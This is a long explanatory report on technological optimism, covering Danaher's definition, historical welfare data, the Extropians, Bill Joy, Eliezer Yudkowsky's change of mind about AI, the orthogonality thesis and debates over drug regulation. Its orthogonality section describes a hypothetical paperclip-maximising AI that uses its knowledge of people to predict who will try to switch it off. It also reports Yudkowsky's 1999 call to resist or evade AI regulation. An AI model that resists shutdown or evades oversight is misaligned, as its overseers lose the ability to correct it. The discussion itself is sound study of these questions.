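# Technological optimism, effective accelerationism, and the optimists who came to fear AI

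## What technological optimism claims

Technological optimism, or techno-optimism, is the view that technology does more good than harm and will continue to do so. It is weaker than technological utopianism, which expects technology to bring about an ideal society. Many technological optimists also believe that governments should mostly leave inventors and companies free to develop new things. People with very different politics have held versions of the basic view, including nineteenth-century socialists, Soviet planners and the libertarian entrepreneurs of Silicon Valley in the 1990s. Technological optimists now disagree about artificial intelligence. Some see AI as the next and largest in a long run of beneficial inventions, while others remain enthusiastic about nearly every other technology but have come to see AI as a danger to the human species.

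### Danaher's definition

The philosopher John Danaher's "Techno-optimism: an Analysis, an Evaluation and a Modest Defence" (2022) is one of the few systematic treatments of technological optimism. He defines a techno-optimist as someone who believes that the good in the world does or will outweigh the bad, and that technology is a main reason for this. Someone who thinks life is improving because of better laws is therefore an optimist but not a techno-optimist.

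Danaher's test is stricter than ordinary speech. Most people would call someone an optimist if she firmly believes that technology will make the world much better, even if she has no opinion on whether good will outweigh bad overall. A rival definition therefore ignores the overall balance. Under it, a person is optimistic about a technology if she thinks its arrival is preferable to going without it, given all the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Hardly anyone would welcome an invention with an 80% chance of doing good and a 20% chance of ending humankind. Similarly, a person can think that AI will probably turn out well and still be a pessimist about it by this definition.

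Versions of the view differ in strength (technology guarantees the good outcome, or merely helps), in time frame (the good already prevails, or will one day) and in how much they leave to human choice. The version that leaves least to choice draws on technological determinism, the belief that technology is the main driver of social change and that nobody can stop it. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a critical study of how AI executives talk, finds that this belief underlies a doctrine that adds the value judgement that change driven by technology is progress and technical solutions are better than all others. Danaher, by contrast, thinks the strong forms of optimism are hard to justify, partly because the future effects of technology are hard to predict. He defends a modest form in which the good result depends on what people do.

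In *Thoughts on techno-optimism* (2023), the economics blogger Noah Smith drew up a similar scheme, a two-by-two chart that sorts optimists as positive or normative (in economists' usage, concerned with what is or with what ought to be) and as active or passive. Dave Karpf, who calls himself a tech pragmatist, replied that Smith was one too but had not yet adopted the name. Their disagreement is partly about a label, but Karpf has a point, because the more a good result depends on human effort, the less one can infer from the word "optimist" about which policies a person will support.

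### Four premises

Danaher's definition does not by itself yield the conclusion that governments should leave technology alone, or that they should leave AI alone. That takes a longer argument, with four premises:

1. Technology has been good on balance.
2. It will go on being good by default.
3. Restricting it usually costs more than the harm prevented.
4. AI is no exception.

Premise 1 is a claim about history, and premise 2 is a forecast based on it. Premise 3 is as much about governments as about machines. Someone could accept the first two premises but reject the third because some of the technologies with the best records, such as medicines and airliners, developed under heavy regulation. Premise 4 does not follow from the others, because "by default" and "usually" both allow exceptions.

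### The record behind premise 1

For most of history, about half of all children died before they grew up. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) compiles evidence from burial sites, parish registers and early statistics. In Sweden, which founded the first national statistical office in 1749, 40% of children died before the age of 15 between 1750 and 1780. Across 17 hunter-gatherer societies, the average was 49%. Slow population growth is separate evidence for these figures, because couples had many children and a large share of them must have died for populations to grow so little. Worldwide, the share of children who die has fallen from one in four in 1950 to about 4% now.

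International agencies more often count deaths before the age of five, a narrower measure that is not directly comparable with those figures. The WHO's *Child mortality (under 5 years)* (2026) puts the global rate at 37.4 deaths per 1,000 live births in 2024, less than half the rate in 2000.

Extreme poverty has fallen too. The World Bank draws the line at $3 per person per day. Daniel Gerszon Mahler (2026) estimates in *Extreme Poverty* that about 60% of the world's people lived below that line in 1950 and about 10% do today. The World Bank's *Poverty* page puts the number at around 2.3 billion people in 1990 and 811 million in 2026. The older estimates are much less reliable than the recent ones. Few countries ran household surveys in the 1950s, so for those years Mahler works backwards from economic growth, with strong assumptions about how much of that growth reached the poor.

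Researchers dispute the trend before 1950. Our World in Data's *How do we know the history of extreme poverty?* follows the poverty researcher Martin Ravallion, who charted a continuous decline over two centuries. Jason Hickel disagrees in *Extreme poverty isn’t natural, it’s created*, citing economic historians who found that eighteenth-century living standards in much of Asia matched or exceeded Europe's. He doubts that Asia had always been as poor as it was in 1981, when 50 to 60% of people were extremely poor. If Hickel is right, people in some places became poorer during the first century or more of industrial technology, though extreme poverty has still fallen since 1981.

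Prices give a cleaner series because one can follow the same good for centuries. In Britain, the price of a million lumen-hours of light (a 100-watt incandescent bulb burning for about 26 days) fell about 16,000-fold, from around £34,000 in the early fourteenth century to £2.15 in 2023, in 2000 prices. Our World in Data's *The price of lighting has dropped over 99.9% since 1700* takes both prices from the economic historian Roger Fouquet.

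How much technology contributed to these gains varies. It accounts for most of the improvement in lighting, though Our World in Data also credits infrastructure and institutions. Child survival is harder to attribute because, as Our World in Data's *Child mortality rate* page explains, it depends on healthcare, nutrition, clean water, sanitation and living standards all being good at once. An optimist can answer that parents in every earlier society also wanted their children to live, and that for thousands of generations nothing they tried made a lasting difference. European surgeons practised bloodletting for almost two thousand years, and it harmed their patients. Wanting progress was not enough, and better knowledge and tools are the most obvious candidates for what changed. This is a good argument for premise 1, though it doesn't measure technology's share of the gains.

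The same figures give less support to premise 2. According to the WHO, under-five mortality fell between 2015 and 2024 at less than half the yearly pace of 2000 to 2015. Mahler projects that if countries stay on their present paths, extreme poverty will rise to around 15% of the world's population by 2050, an increase of more than 600 million people. So "by default" cannot mean "whatever anyone does". However, the causes Mahler examines are conflict, economic mismanagement and corruption, none of which is a failure of technology. Premise 2 still holds in a narrower form, that new technology tends to make life better where institutions work tolerably well.

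### From old technologies to a new kind

Technology's long record of doing good is a reason to start by expecting the next invention to do good too, and to ask those who predict disaster for an argument. The record also suggests that delay can do harm. Some 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, most of them from causes that medicine can prevent or treat, and a rule that holds back a remedy by a year harms the people it would have helped, even if nobody can identify them.

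The record is far weaker evidence about rare and total disasters. Suppose a historian lists a hundred major technologies, none of which destroyed civilisation, and each had the same independent probability *p* of doing so. The probability of surviving all hundred is (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>, which stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 3%. By the usual statistical standard, then, surviving all hundred does not rule out a 3% chance that the next one destroys civilisation. The evidence is even weaker than this calculation suggests, because a civilisation that had destroyed itself would have no historians to draw up the list.

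The calculation also assumes that the next technology will resemble the last hundred, which is the very point in dispute when the technology is of a new kind. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives the example of the atomic bomb. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the American navy's weapons well, declared as an expert in explosives that it would never go off. But his experience was with chemical explosives. Nobody would have guessed from the record of earlier weapons that two inert lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city when brought together in the right way.

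*Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century* accepts much of techno-optimism but argues that technology's own growing power has made the simple version out of date. It compares this to early economics. Early economists studied economies without limited companies, trade unions or modern labour markets, and their theories were often right for their time but wrong later, sometimes disastrously.

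Neither example shows that AI is such a case. The bomb worked, and civilisation has survived. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that with useful and harmful techniques "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs", but who still thought that humans had a knack for coming through such trials. Nielsen also acknowledges that he does not argue in detail for catastrophe from AI. He suspects that people's views on it depend heavily on their training, because physicists have a feeling for how much destructive power may lie hidden in nature, which economists mostly lack, while economists understand scarcity better than physicists do. An optimist may fairly add that "this one is different" is easy to claim of any invention, so anyone who makes an exception for AI has to say how it differs.

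### The terms of the dispute about AI

The differences people name mostly concern systems more capable than today's. Nielsen defines *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as a system that can quickly learn to do nearly all human intellectual tasks about as well as an intelligent person, or better. *Superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every such task. People who argue about whether AGI is near often mean different things by it.

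*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. The worry about misalignment rests largely on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a more intelligent machine isn't necessarily kinder. Nielsen warns against treating alignment as the whole problem, because a superintelligence that perfectly obeyed a doomsday cult would still be a catastrophe. He thinks the fundamental question is how much power the system gives to whoever directs it, including the system itself.

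An *AI agent* is a system that uses tools such as a web browser or a code terminal to carry out tasks over many steps. An agent can cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice causes harm only if a person acts on it.

*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, for instance under a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. *p(doom)* is a person's own estimate of the chance that AI will cause such an outcome. The term is a half-joking use of notation from probability theory. The estimate is a degree of belief, since there are no past cases to count. Different people's figures may not be comparable, because one person may mean extinction this century, another may mean any permanent loss of control, and a third may be assuming that somebody builds superintelligence. Someone with a p(doom) of 20% also sees an 80% chance of avoiding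 doom, so the same person can sound hopeful in one interview and terrified in the next.

### Giving up the fourth premise alone

An engineer might want governments to approve nuclear power stations faster, support genetically modified crops and believe that slow drug approval kills more patients than it saves. She can accept the first three premises and reject premise 4 without contradicting herself. In her view, technology has a good record because people controlled their tools and survived to correct the failures. A misaligned superintelligence would remove both conditions, so she wants strict limits on the most capable AI and on little else.

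Her position is consistent because her reason is specific to AI. If she had said only that nobody can foresee the consequences of AI, the same reason would have counted against electricity and vaccines, and she would have had to give up premise 2 as well.

Real cases are rarely so neat. Nielsen worked largely on AI from 2011 to 2015 and began to doubt the wisdom of it later in the decade. He then came to ask whether science and technology in general might one day yield a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure that a small group could use to do catastrophic damage to humanity, and he grew uneasy about all his technical projects. That is a doubt about premise 2. But he writes that he would probably leave the question to future generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon, so AI made the problem urgent for him even though it was not the only source of the danger.

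### Who counts as an adherent

In this report, three kinds of people count as technological optimists. The first are members of movements with a declared programme, such as effective accelerationism, which began online in 2022 and whose supporters want AI developed as fast as possible. The second are writers who have called themselves optimists, such as Smith. The third are people who built AI expecting good results, whether or not they called themselves optimists.

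Members of a movement have usually put their premises in writing, so a reader can check which ones they dropped when they changed their minds. One often has to infer a builder's earlier beliefs from his career, and he may never have had a general view about technology or regulation. If he comes to fear AI, he has changed his mind about AI, but it would be a mistake to count him as someone who once held all four premises. Builders also have money and reputation at stake, which can make them slow to admit a danger, or quick to announce one when the warning makes their product seem powerful.

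## The Extropians and early changes of mind, 1980s to 2008

The economist Julian Simon gave a reason to expect technology to keep doing good. In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), he argued that scarcity tends to correct itself. When a material runs short, its price rises, and people can make or save money by finding more of it, using less of it or inventing a substitute. He concluded that human ingenuity is the most important resource and that a larger population has more of it. Simon's best-known opponent was the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had written that he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000.

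Simon proposed a bet that would be easier to settle. Ehrlich could choose any raw materials and any date more than a year away, and Simon would bet that their inflation-adjusted prices would fall by then. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on paper they bought $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980. If the $1,000 basket cost more in real terms ten years later, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but the real prices of all five metals fell. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

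Simon was also lucky. Economists later reran the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not. Metal prices swing with wars, booms and cartels, so one decade is poor evidence about either man's theory. The long run is better evidence for Simon's mechanism, since people have used far more metal without running out. But the mechanism works only if a shortage develops slowly enough for prices to rise and people to respond, which doesn't happen before a sudden catastrophe.

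### The Extropians

The philosopher Max More took this confidence much further. Born in Bristol in 1964 and educated at Oxford, he moved to California and in 1988 co-founded a magazine called *Extropy*. The name, meant as the opposite of entropy, stood for a system's intelligence, order and capacity to grow. An early version of his principles listed boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The last of these, the idea that good arrangements emerge without anyone directing them, gave the movement a libertarian leaning. He later wrote a "proactionary principle" to defend the freedom to innovate.

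The Extropians hoped to abolish ageing, to copy human minds into computers and to build things with molecular nanotechnology, machines that could assemble objects atom by atom. Many were interested in cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine will revive them, and More himself ran the cryonics organisation Alcor from 2010 to 2020. From 1991 they argued on an email list. Most of them probably accepted all four premises set out earlier. They expected AI to bring about most of the other things they wanted, so they did not think of it as a possible exception to technology's good record.

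They took the word for that event, "singularity", from the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that people would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and that the change would be comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. He said nobody could extrapolate from the past to what would come after it.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil complained that most people hold an "intuitive linear" view of the future, in which the coming decades bring roughly as much change as the last few did. He argued that technology grows exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period, and that the rate of exponential growth is itself rising. He thought the overall pace of progress was doubling about every ten years. From this he extrapolated that a century would contain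 roughly 15,000 to 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace at which the century began.

Kurzweil's series for computing power is based on measurable quantities. His wider claim about progress is weaker, because someone has to decide which inventions count as milestones, and recent ones are easier to remember. Computers also became enormously faster during the twentieth century without a matching rise in economic growth. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had a more modest reason for not spending his life on the matter: there were vastly easier questions to answer first. Even if Kurzweil was right about the speed, a curve of computing power doesn't show whether the result will be good for anyone.

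### Joy's case for giving some technologies up

A conversation with Kurzweil in 1998 alarmed Bill Joy, a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had spent his career building the tools that Kurzweil's forecast relied on. In April 2000 he published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired* about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics.

He compared the new technologies with the weapons of the twentieth century. A nuclear bomb needs rare materials and a large industrial effort, so in practice only states have built one. The new technologies would mostly need knowledge and cheap computers, which small groups could obtain. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, their products might also copy themselves. If a device and its copies each made another copy every six minutes, there would be about a thousand after an hour and a billion after three.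 An accident or one malicious person could then do damage that had once required an army.

Joy proposed "relinquishment". He wanted people to stop developing technologies that were too dangerous and to limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. Inspectors would verify compliance, as they do under arms treaties, and scientists would swear something like the Hippocratic oath.

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid replied the same year. They accused Joy of tunnel vision because he had projected how the technologies would advance but not how society would change. Governments, courts, markets and protesters shape an invention as it develops. Their best example was genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable until European shoppers and campaigners turned against it. They also pointed out that self-replicating nanotechnology was barely a design,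 and nobody has yet built the machine that Joy feared.

Their general argument has the same limit as Simon's. Shoppers could refuse modified food because it arrived slowly and publicly and did not kill them. Society has less chance to correct the release of a replicating device that no one can recall. Joy's remedy has different weaknesses. Medicine needed the knowledge he wanted to limit, and any country that kept its promise would have had to trust the others to keep theirs.

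Joy gave up more than the fourth premise, because his objection applied to any technology that is cheap, powerful and able to reproduce. AI was only part of one of his three examples.

### Yudkowsky's argument for speed

The best-documented early change of mind about AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's. He joined the Extropians' mailing list as a teenager and later became one of the most prominent people warning that AI could cause human extinction. The record includes texts he wrote before the change and a long account of it that he wrote afterwards.

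In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls his father saying that if the present system had existed a hundred years earlier, it would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle's reply to those who predicted famine and exhausted resources. He came to see history as a long struggle between the engineers who had raised living standards and the people who had opposed vaccines and steam engines. When people said that technology had risks as well as benefits, he suspected they wanted easy applause or regulation.

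Yudkowsky then borrowed Vinge's *True Names* from a library. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message in the list's archive, he recalled reading one sentence about the singularity and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later, in November 1996, he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity". Its opening, reprinted in the blog post *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity*, supposes that computing speed doubles every two years of work and asks what happens when computers do the work. The first doubling after AI reaches human level takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4). The singularity would arrive in 2021 by his numbers, and he added that he would like to do it sooner. His announcement to the list, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's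 Law*, gave readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life", to reach the singularity as fast as possible.

The sum holds only if faster thinking is all research needs. If experiments or chip factories take a fixed amount of time, its terms stop shrinking.

His moral argument mattered more to what came later. Some on the list found his tone religious, and in December he defended it in *Re: Singularity-worship*. People justify most of their goals by other goals, he wrote. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue in order to stop an itch. A sufficiently intelligent being would question every goal in the chain and look for one that justified itself, and such a goal would hold for all minds, just as a correct explanation of consciousness would. He concluded that the "Powers", his name for superintelligent beings, would be ethical and would not kill humanity. He thought it dangerous to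 give them built-in rules, which might get in the way. Ethically speaking, he did not mind being "ground up for spare atoms" if human lives turned out to have no objective meaning.

By 1997 he had a tighter version, which he sets out in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, another of the 2008 posts. Its steps run roughly as follows:

1. Either life has a meaning or it has none.
2. If it has none, every outcome is worth the same, so this possibility cannot favour one choice over another.
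3. If it has one, humans have failed to discover it, and a superintelligence could succeed.
4. A mind that discovers what it should do will do it.
5. Building a superintelligence is therefore the right choice in every case that counts.

If *q* is the probability that life has meaning, the expected advantage of building over not building is *q* × (the gain if life has meaning) + (1 − *q*) × 0. The possibility that life has no meaning therefore adds nothing for or against building. Anyone who objected that the machine would kill everybody seemed to have to accept that either killing everybody was right or nothing was wrong.

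The argument depends on step 4, which Yudkowsky said in 2008 he had never noticed he was assuming. The 1996 message suggests that he had come closer to noticing it than he remembered. In it he wrote that the Power would be ethical "depending on the ability" of the discovered meaning to override its built-in goals. That condition is very nearly step 4, but he went on as though it had been met.

### The institute and the first doubts

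A debate in 1997 or 1998 shook part of Yudkowsky's optimism. Fellow enthusiasts claimed that defence against hostile nanotechnology would be easy, with unbreakable walls of diamond. He replied that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon and that attackers had held the advantage since 1945. During the argument he saw for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at stake.

He decided that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology, which gave him a new reason to keep his existing plan rather than slow down. This was a crude form of what others would call differential technological development, with AI as the protective technology.

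In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed that programmers build a "seed AI", less intelligent than a human but able to redesign itself, and then let it improve its own ability to improve. He wanted this done by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He wrote that supporters should resist attempts to regulate AI and evade the rules if resistance failed, and that the project might have to move to Australia or China. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was founded in July 2000 to do this work, with money from Brian Atkins.

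As Yudkowsky tells it in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, within the same year it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. Atkins, his benefactor, was probably one of them. By Yudkowsky's own theory such a preference did not matter, but people who held it had a reason to oppose the project, and he did not want to mislead Atkins. So he began to ask how to write a fallback morality into a machine, in case it failed to find one by itself.

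He thought of this as a minor fix. It led him to write a 2001 design study on how to make an AI benevolent. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* treats the outcome as an open question and warns that AI and human psychology are likely to differ. But he still regarded such work as a precaution, and was not yet convinced that a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips.

### How the belief broke

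A plot device convinced him. *My Naturalistic Awakening* tells how, around 2002, he was writing a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced a particular outcome to occur. The effect had no mind, but if C had to happen, then B had to happen before it, and A before that. He already knew two other processes that steer events towards unlikely results, natural selection and human intelligence. Comparing the three, he saw what they had in common and called it an *optimization process*, meaning anything that squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible.

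This removed the word "goal" from the argument, and with it much of what had made step 4 attractive. People imagine a mind with a goal as somebody who wants something and might reconsider it, but they don't expect a physical effect to reconsider. Yudkowsky now pictured an AI as a model that connects possible actions to their outcomes, together with a function that ranks the outcomes. With a different ranking, the same machinery would steer toward different outcomes.

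*Could Anything Be Right?* adds a second difficulty. He had assumed that a superintelligence could work out the correct morality because it was superintelligent. But it would need a procedure for doing so, and perhaps a procedure for finding that procedure. The programmers would have to give it something to start from, and he had no idea what that was.

He then looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997. So far as the design was coherent at all, it would have wiped out humanity and filled space with general-purpose tools, including computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

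In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates this realisation to late 2002. He had known for years that a project could fail, but had never quite believed it. He compares himself to a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt because a fatal crash does not seem like something that can happen. He had accepted that individuals might die, but had treated the Future as indestructible. He now understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me", and that neither good intentions nor being more careful than rival projects would protect him. He decided to stop until he knew how to build AI safely.

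This account is Yudkowsky's own, written six years later. He admits that he cannot bear to reread his old writing, that witnesses have corrected him, and that he is unsure of the order of events. But the messages and plans from 1996 to 2000 independently show that he held the belief and acted on it. Yudkowsky and Ruby's index to the posts, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, dates the final step to 2003.

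He gave up little else. In *Raised in Technophilia* he still defends his childhood view of regulators, citing an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 casualties a year while preventing 5,000. One reader objected that the estimate leaves out the quack remedies that nobody tries to sell because they would never be approved. Another thought it a mistake to generalise from medicines to technologies of rising destructive power. Yudkowsky had already made exceptions for machines that might outthink everyone and for a few other technologies, such as nanotechnology and engineered plagues.

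He also still meant to build an AI eventually. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, raised a practical problem with this in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Legg wrote that someone trying to make AI safe without a concrete design would probably miss important things, and that solving the safety problem first would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the careful project would lose the race. Another commenter replied that there is no point in arriving sooner without knowing that the destination is good. Both points seem right. Legg gave a reason to doubt that one cautious group could protect anybody, and the other commenter denied that this was a reason to be less cautious.

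### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had also taken part in the Extropians' discussions, and later estimated how much is lost by delaying technology. In 2012 he gave Yudkowsky's conclusion its standard name, the orthogonality thesis. In his version, an agent's *final* goals, the things it wants for their own sake, can go with almost any level of intelligence.

The usual example is an AI whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Suppose that it chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

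Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*),

where *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if it takes that action, and *U*(*o*) is the number of paperclips in that outcome. Learning more about the world improves *P*. A cleverer machine will predict more accurately how people will react, and it will know that they would hate to lose their planet to a paperclip factory. Nothing in the formula makes that knowledge alter *U*. It is useful to the machine mainly for working out who will try to switch it off.

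A moral realist, who believes that some things are right or wrong whatever anybody thinks, can object that a mind far better than ours at discovering facts should discover moral facts too. Someone who sincerely judges that an act is wrong normally feels some reluctance to do it. On this view, a superintelligence would therefore find out that paperclips are not worth a human life, and would change course. This is the same argument as Yudkowsky's old step 4, except that it doesn't mention the meaning of life.

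The reply is that even if moral facts exist, a machine could know them without being reluctant to violate them. It might know that killing is wrong as it knows the melting point of lead, with the knowledge changing *P* but not *U*. Some realists answer that nobody truly grasps a moral fact without being moved by it. If so, the paperclip machine has not truly grasped it, but it can still predict perfectly which acts humans will call wrong, and it is just as dangerous.

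The realist can also argue that a fully rational mind would examine its final goals and drop the pointless ones. But it would need some standard to judge them pointless, which raises the question of where it got that standard. Here the two sides partly disagree about what "intelligence" means. If the word includes wisdom about what is worth wanting, the thesis is false by definition. But even without that wisdom, being very good at prediction and planning would be enough to make a machine dangerous.

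Aaronson raises a more practical objection, arguing that anyone who accepts that intelligence and values are unrelated can no longer regard education and enlightenment as ways of making people morally better, though they often seem to be. A defender can answer that students already have human sympathies an argument can appeal to, which a machine might lack. This answer works well for a machine built from scratch, but less clearly for one that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

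The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build. It is enough to refute the young Yudkowsky's claim that any superintelligence would be kind. To expect catastrophe, he also had to believe that humans could live with only a very small fraction of the goals a machine might have, and that builders who don't know how to choose a machine's goals will almost certainly give it other ones.

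## The case against regulating new technology

The third premise of technological optimism is that restricting technology usually does more harm than it prevents. People had written about this premise long before AI became their main subject, and economists who studied American drug law in the 1970s supplied much of the evidence. Max More and later writers turned the premise into a general rule about who should have to prove what before a new technology goes on sale.

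### Who has to prove what

They opposed the precautionary principle, which has weaker and stronger forms. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments adopted a weak form, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A strong form would prohibit any new technology until someone had proved scientifically that it would not harm health or the environment. The later Wingspread Declaration comes close to this. It doesn't require the threatened damage to be serious or the remedy to be cost-effective, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the new activity.

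In *The Proactionary Principle* (2004), More rejected both forms. He argued that the freedom to innovate is so valuable that those who want to restrict it should bear the burden of proof. In his view, they should judge risks by the available science rather than popular perception, count the benefits a restriction would forgo, keep any measure proportionate to the probable harm, and put known threats before hypothetical ones. He wrote that applying the precautionary principle widely in the past would have prevented the use of chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays.

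This argument works better against the strong form than the weak one. More complained that believers in precaution treat restrictions as harmless, but the Rio wording specifies cost-effective measures, so anyone applying it has to consider what a restriction costs. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein found a deeper fault in the strong form, that it forbids everything. Banning a pesticide may make food more expensive and so damage health, and nobody can prove beforehand that it won't, so a regulator who took the principle literally could neither allow the pesticide nor ban it.

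More's principle also allows greater caution than his examples suggest. It gives irreversible harms priority over temporary ones, and it discounts a harm only as far as people can adapt to it. Someone could follow these rules and still want to stop a technology. The principle makes it harder to justify doing so to prevent a new kind of disaster, because it puts known threats ahead of hypothetical ones, and such a disaster remains hypothetical until it happens.

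Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) gave the optimists' position its best-known name. Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre in Virginia, argued that people should generally be free to try new technologies and business models without asking officials first. He wrote that an invention should go ahead unless someone makes a compelling case that it will bring serious harm, and that "problems, if they develop at all, can be addressed later".

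Thierer's main example was the internet. In 1982 a handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending commercial email over ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, was illegal, and commercial use remained forbidden until 1989. Web browsers, online shops and search engines followed once the network opened. Thierer's point is that restrictions can block benefits like these, which the people who wrote the rule probably couldn't imagine. But the government was restricting a network that its own agencies managed, so the example is weaker evidence against safety rules for things that private companies invent.

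### Why a regulator may be too cautious

The argument needs some reason to think that regulators get the balance wrong in a predictable direction, and one is the way the public assigns blame. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) quotes Alexander Schmidt, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as saying that Congress had held so many hearings to criticise drug approvals that his agency hadn't tried to count them. He said the agency could not find a single hearing into a failure to approve. Patients injured by a drug can testify, but when a patient dies because a drug arrived a year too late, his family doesn't know that it would have saved him.

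A single decision with invented numbers shows how this can cost lives. Suppose that a heart drug has done well in its first trials. If it is as safe as it looks, it will save 2,000 lives a year. The regulator thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden defect, in which case the drug will save nobody and kill 5,000 people before doctors notice and stop prescribing it. One more year of trials would settle the question. Approving the drug now instead of next year then saves, on average,

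0.9 × 2,000 − 0.1 × 5,000 = 1,300 lives.

Suppose a new drug has a 90% chance of saving 2,000 people during the time an extra trial would take, and a 10% chance of killing 5,000. Approving it now would lead to 500 expected deaths and waiting would lead to 1,800, so a regulator who cared only about lives would approve it. But if the drug proved harmful, everyone would trace the 5,000 deaths to him, while nobody would blame him for the deaths caused by waiting. He therefore has a strong incentive to order the extra trial.

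Seidman noticed that the same bias can produce too little regulation. People will spend almost any amount to rescue a trapped miner but comparatively little to make mines safer, because they don't yet know whom the safety measures will save. When the future victims of a new product can't yet be identified, politicians have more reason to please its makers.

A second argument against regulation is that it can protect established companies from competition. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it to keep competitors out. Even without lobbying, a fixed cost is a greater burden on a small firm. A $10 million licence equals 1% of annual sales for a company that sells $1 billion of goods a year, but half of annual sales for one that sells $20 million. Drug approval became such a cost. Seidman reports that Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages to the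 FDA for one product in 1938 and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968. The economists Grabowski and Vernon found that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinational firms, which were better able to bear the higher costs and risks.

The third reason is that people learn about a technology's faults by using it. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer says that strict precaution would have banned planes, trains and cars, which were all dangerous at first and became safer through trial and error. This is true, but learning from use depends on somebody recording the failures and having the power to act on them. Air travel became safe partly because investigators examined crashes and governments could ground aircraft or require changes to them.

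### The American drug law of 1962

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept it off the American market because she thought its makers had not tested it adequately. The scare helped get the Kefauver-Harris amendments through Congress in 1962. Manufacturers, who already had to show that a new drug was safe, now also had to show that it worked. The amendments also gave the FDA control over human trials and removed the deadline for its decisions.

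Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure how much the law had reduced the introduction of new drugs. American companies had introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year as medicines from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, Peltzman built a statistical model in which companies develop more drugs when they expect a larger market. He fitted it to the years before the law, using the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. The model predicted 41 new compounds a year for the 1960s, and he attributed the whole gap between that prediction and the actual number to the law.

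Having fewer new drugs would do no harm if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman looked for signs that the law had screened out bad drugs. If doctors had been falling for exaggerated claims before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped as doctors learned how well the drugs worked, but sales mostly held up. He estimated that patients lost $300 to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared, and about $50 million more because established drugs faced less competition. Patients saved at most $100 to $150 million on ineffective drugs, and he thought the true saving was less than half of that. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on everything Americans spent on medicines.

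One of his own checks gave his argument less support. Using the American Medical Association's evaluations, he found reason to doubt the value of 16 of the 80 new drugs introduced just before the law, but only 9 of the 94 introduced after it. He considered the difference statistically too weak and the sums of money too small to change his conclusion.

The most serious objection, made by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, is that the model includes only the demand for drugs, so anything else that changed after 1962 counts as an effect of the law. Researchers might have used up the easiest discoveries. Regardless of the law, thalidomide had made companies and doctors more careful, and better science had made safety testing more expensive. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, adds that the decline began some months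 before the law took effect and also occurred in other countries. He also doubts that a drug's sales measure its benefit to health, because worthless patent medicines used to sell well.

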